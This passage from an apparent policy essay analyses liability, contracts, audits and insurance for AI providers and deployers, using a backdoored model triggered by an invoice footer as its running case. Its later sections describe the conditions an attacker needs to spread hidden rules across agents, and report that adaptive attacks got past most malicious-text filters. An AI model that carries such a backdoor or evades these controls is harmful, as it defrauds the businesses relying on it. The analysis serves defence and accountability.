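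The duty of care also fails if victims seldom win. A provider that skips the search saves $4 million and risks owing $10 million, so it will search only if it expects to pay for more than 40 per cent of the losses. If courts award only the $5 million in losses that the search would have prevented, it must expect to pay more than 80 per cent of that amount. The bookkeeping firm's contract let the firm recover at most 3 per cent of its loss. At that rate the provider would expect to pay $300,000, so skipping the search would leave it $3.7 million better off.

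Shavell describes a way to restore the incentive to take care when injurers often escape liability. Courts would multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that a victim can hold the injurer liable. A provider held liable for only one in ten of the losses it causes would then owe ten times the loss in that case. Few courts would go that far, and the caps in standard contracts limit damages instead.

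### Why contracts may not get there

In theory, the companies could settle this themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest arrangement no matter whom the law made liable. Suppose the deployers bear every loss and have installed their checks. A search by the provider would cost $4 million and save them another $5 million, so they could pay for it and still come out ahead.

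But each deployer would gain at most $1,000, which wouldn't buy much of a lawyer's time. The search also protects every deployer, including those that refuse to contribute. Each saves $5,000 and wouldn't pay more than that, so at least 800 of the 1,000 must contribute to cover the cost of the search, and each would rather be among the 200 that don't. A deployer that did pay couldn't easily tell whether the provider had searched thoroughly. Herbosch adds that experiments have given Coase's theorem only weak support, and that AI's unpredictability makes informed bargaining even harder.

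A more detailed model leads to a similar conclusion. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses one provider that serves several competing firms. The provider decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its own fee, decides how much training to add, and competes for customers. Only the firms lose money when the model fails, but they will pay more for a safer one, so the provider has some reason to invest. It may still invest too little, because the fees return only part of what the firms gain. When the firms pay by subscription and add training of their own, the provider's investment, as a share of the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, is roughly

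φ^(1/(1 − t)),

where φ is the provider's bargaining power and t measures how well its safety data carries over to the firms' tasks (both lie between 0 and 1). If both are one half, the provider invests about a quarter of that level. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate one at a time.

Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profits. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for the provider's model doesn't lower the overall level of safety training. A moderate standard may not raise it either, because firms that add their own training cut back as the provider does more. A very strict standard might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, not catastrophes, so it fits accidental misbehaviour better than backdoors, which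 extra clean data may hardly affect.

### Making care visible

A duty of care is useful only if someone can tell whether the provider met it. Several measures now under discussion would help, though none of them finds a trigger.

Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, a blog post by Wickey Wang, proposes audited reports like those AWS gives its cloud customers. Model companies would report on their handling of training data, their safety work and their response to vulnerabilities. The companies that build products, the businesses that use them and the teams that install them would each document their own layer. CoSAI already lists evidence that each party should produce, but Wang wants an independent auditor to check it. Under a duty of care, a report confirming that a provider searched its data may be enough, but only if someone has first defined a proper search. A clear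 definition would also protect providers, because companies may spend too much on precautions when courts misjudge who was careful, as Shavell notes.

Incident reports between the parties would be cheap and could reveal patterns that no single company sees. If each of 1,000 deployers has one inexplicable payment every five years, each will probably blame a bad invoice. A provider that received all the reports would see 200 a year. But deployers may hesitate to put an embarrassing loss in writing, and providers may not want warnings that would stop them from saying they didn't know. Reporting would probably need to be compulsory or come with a promise of confidentiality.

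Keeping logs and old model versions raises the chance that a victim can prove a case, which is the q in Shavell's formula. Storing the versions needn't be expensive. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K2.5 takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping chips ready to run an old model costs more, but investigators would need them only occasionally. The logs also contain customers' data, which is a harder problem and a reason to limit how long companies keep them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would make the company prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which would give the company its own reasons to keep good records.

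Outside testers can't yet establish before launch that a model has no backdoor, even with generous access. They could do more after an incident, when they have a suspicious phrase to investigate. A tester with access to the provider's systems could search the training data for the words in the wholesaler's invoice footer, run the old version of the model with and without those words, and report the result without revealing the weights or the data. This may be the most useful kind of access for deployers, and a contract could provide for it in advance.

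Compulsory insurance would help when the company responsible can't pay. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before they are certified. The bookkeeping firm's client would then have a better chance of recovering the $2 million. Whether insurance also makes companies more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. It can offer a discount to a deployer that checks account numbers, but it can't easily tell a thorough data search from a poor one. Some insurers are also excluding AI altogether, so companies might be unable to buy the cover a law required. A limited compulsory policy seems more realistic, but it would leave much of the damage uncovered if a fault hit every customer at once.

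### Defences that work whatever the cause

Some controls work even if no one knows whether the fault is in the weights, the memory or a plugin. Matsuoka looks for them by listing the conditions an attacker needs to do large-scale damage through many agents. A hidden rule must be present, last until the attacker needs it, and receive its trigger. The agent must have the authority to act, that authority must extend to something valuable, and the victims must fail to contain the damage and recover. The attack also needs a way to reach many agents.

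Preventing any one of the first six conditions stops the attack by every route, but some conditions are harder to prevent than others. To exclude a hidden rule or its trigger, the defender has to know what the model has learned and where every stored note came from. Limits on authority, protection of valuable targets and independent backups can work outside the model, as the wholesaler's list of approved accounts would. The same limits restrain a model that misbehaves by accident.

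Defences that target how the attack spreads are less dependable on their own, because the rule may arrive in a released model, enter shared memory later, or pass from one agent to another. A company that scans every model it downloads blocks only the first route.

All this depends on every action passing through the outside control. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets doesn't count as one, because the model may be the faulty part. Such controls also make agents less useful. Matsuoka cites a design called CaMeL, which completed 67 per cent of the tasks in a standard test of agents while keeping its security guarantee. Filters that try to recognise malicious text appear to reduce usefulness less, but researchers who adapted their attacks to twelve such defences got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

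Most of these controls belong to the deployer or whoever builds the harness, so the analysis supports the view that deployers should be responsible for containing damage. The provider still has a share of the responsibility, because an agent with permission to write code can write insecure code without exceeding its authority, and a list of approved accounts wouldn't detect that. Matsuoka's backups are also meant to keep a first loss from spreading. They can restore a deleted file but can't recover €40,000 that a thief has already withdrawn.

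The controls also have to be switched on. In one experiment that Matsuoka describes, isolating the agent from its host computer completely stopped an attack that spread between agents built with the OpenClaw software, while a written warning to the agent only reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. The isolation was off by default, and none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could read had it enabled. The makers of the harness were best placed to change that default.
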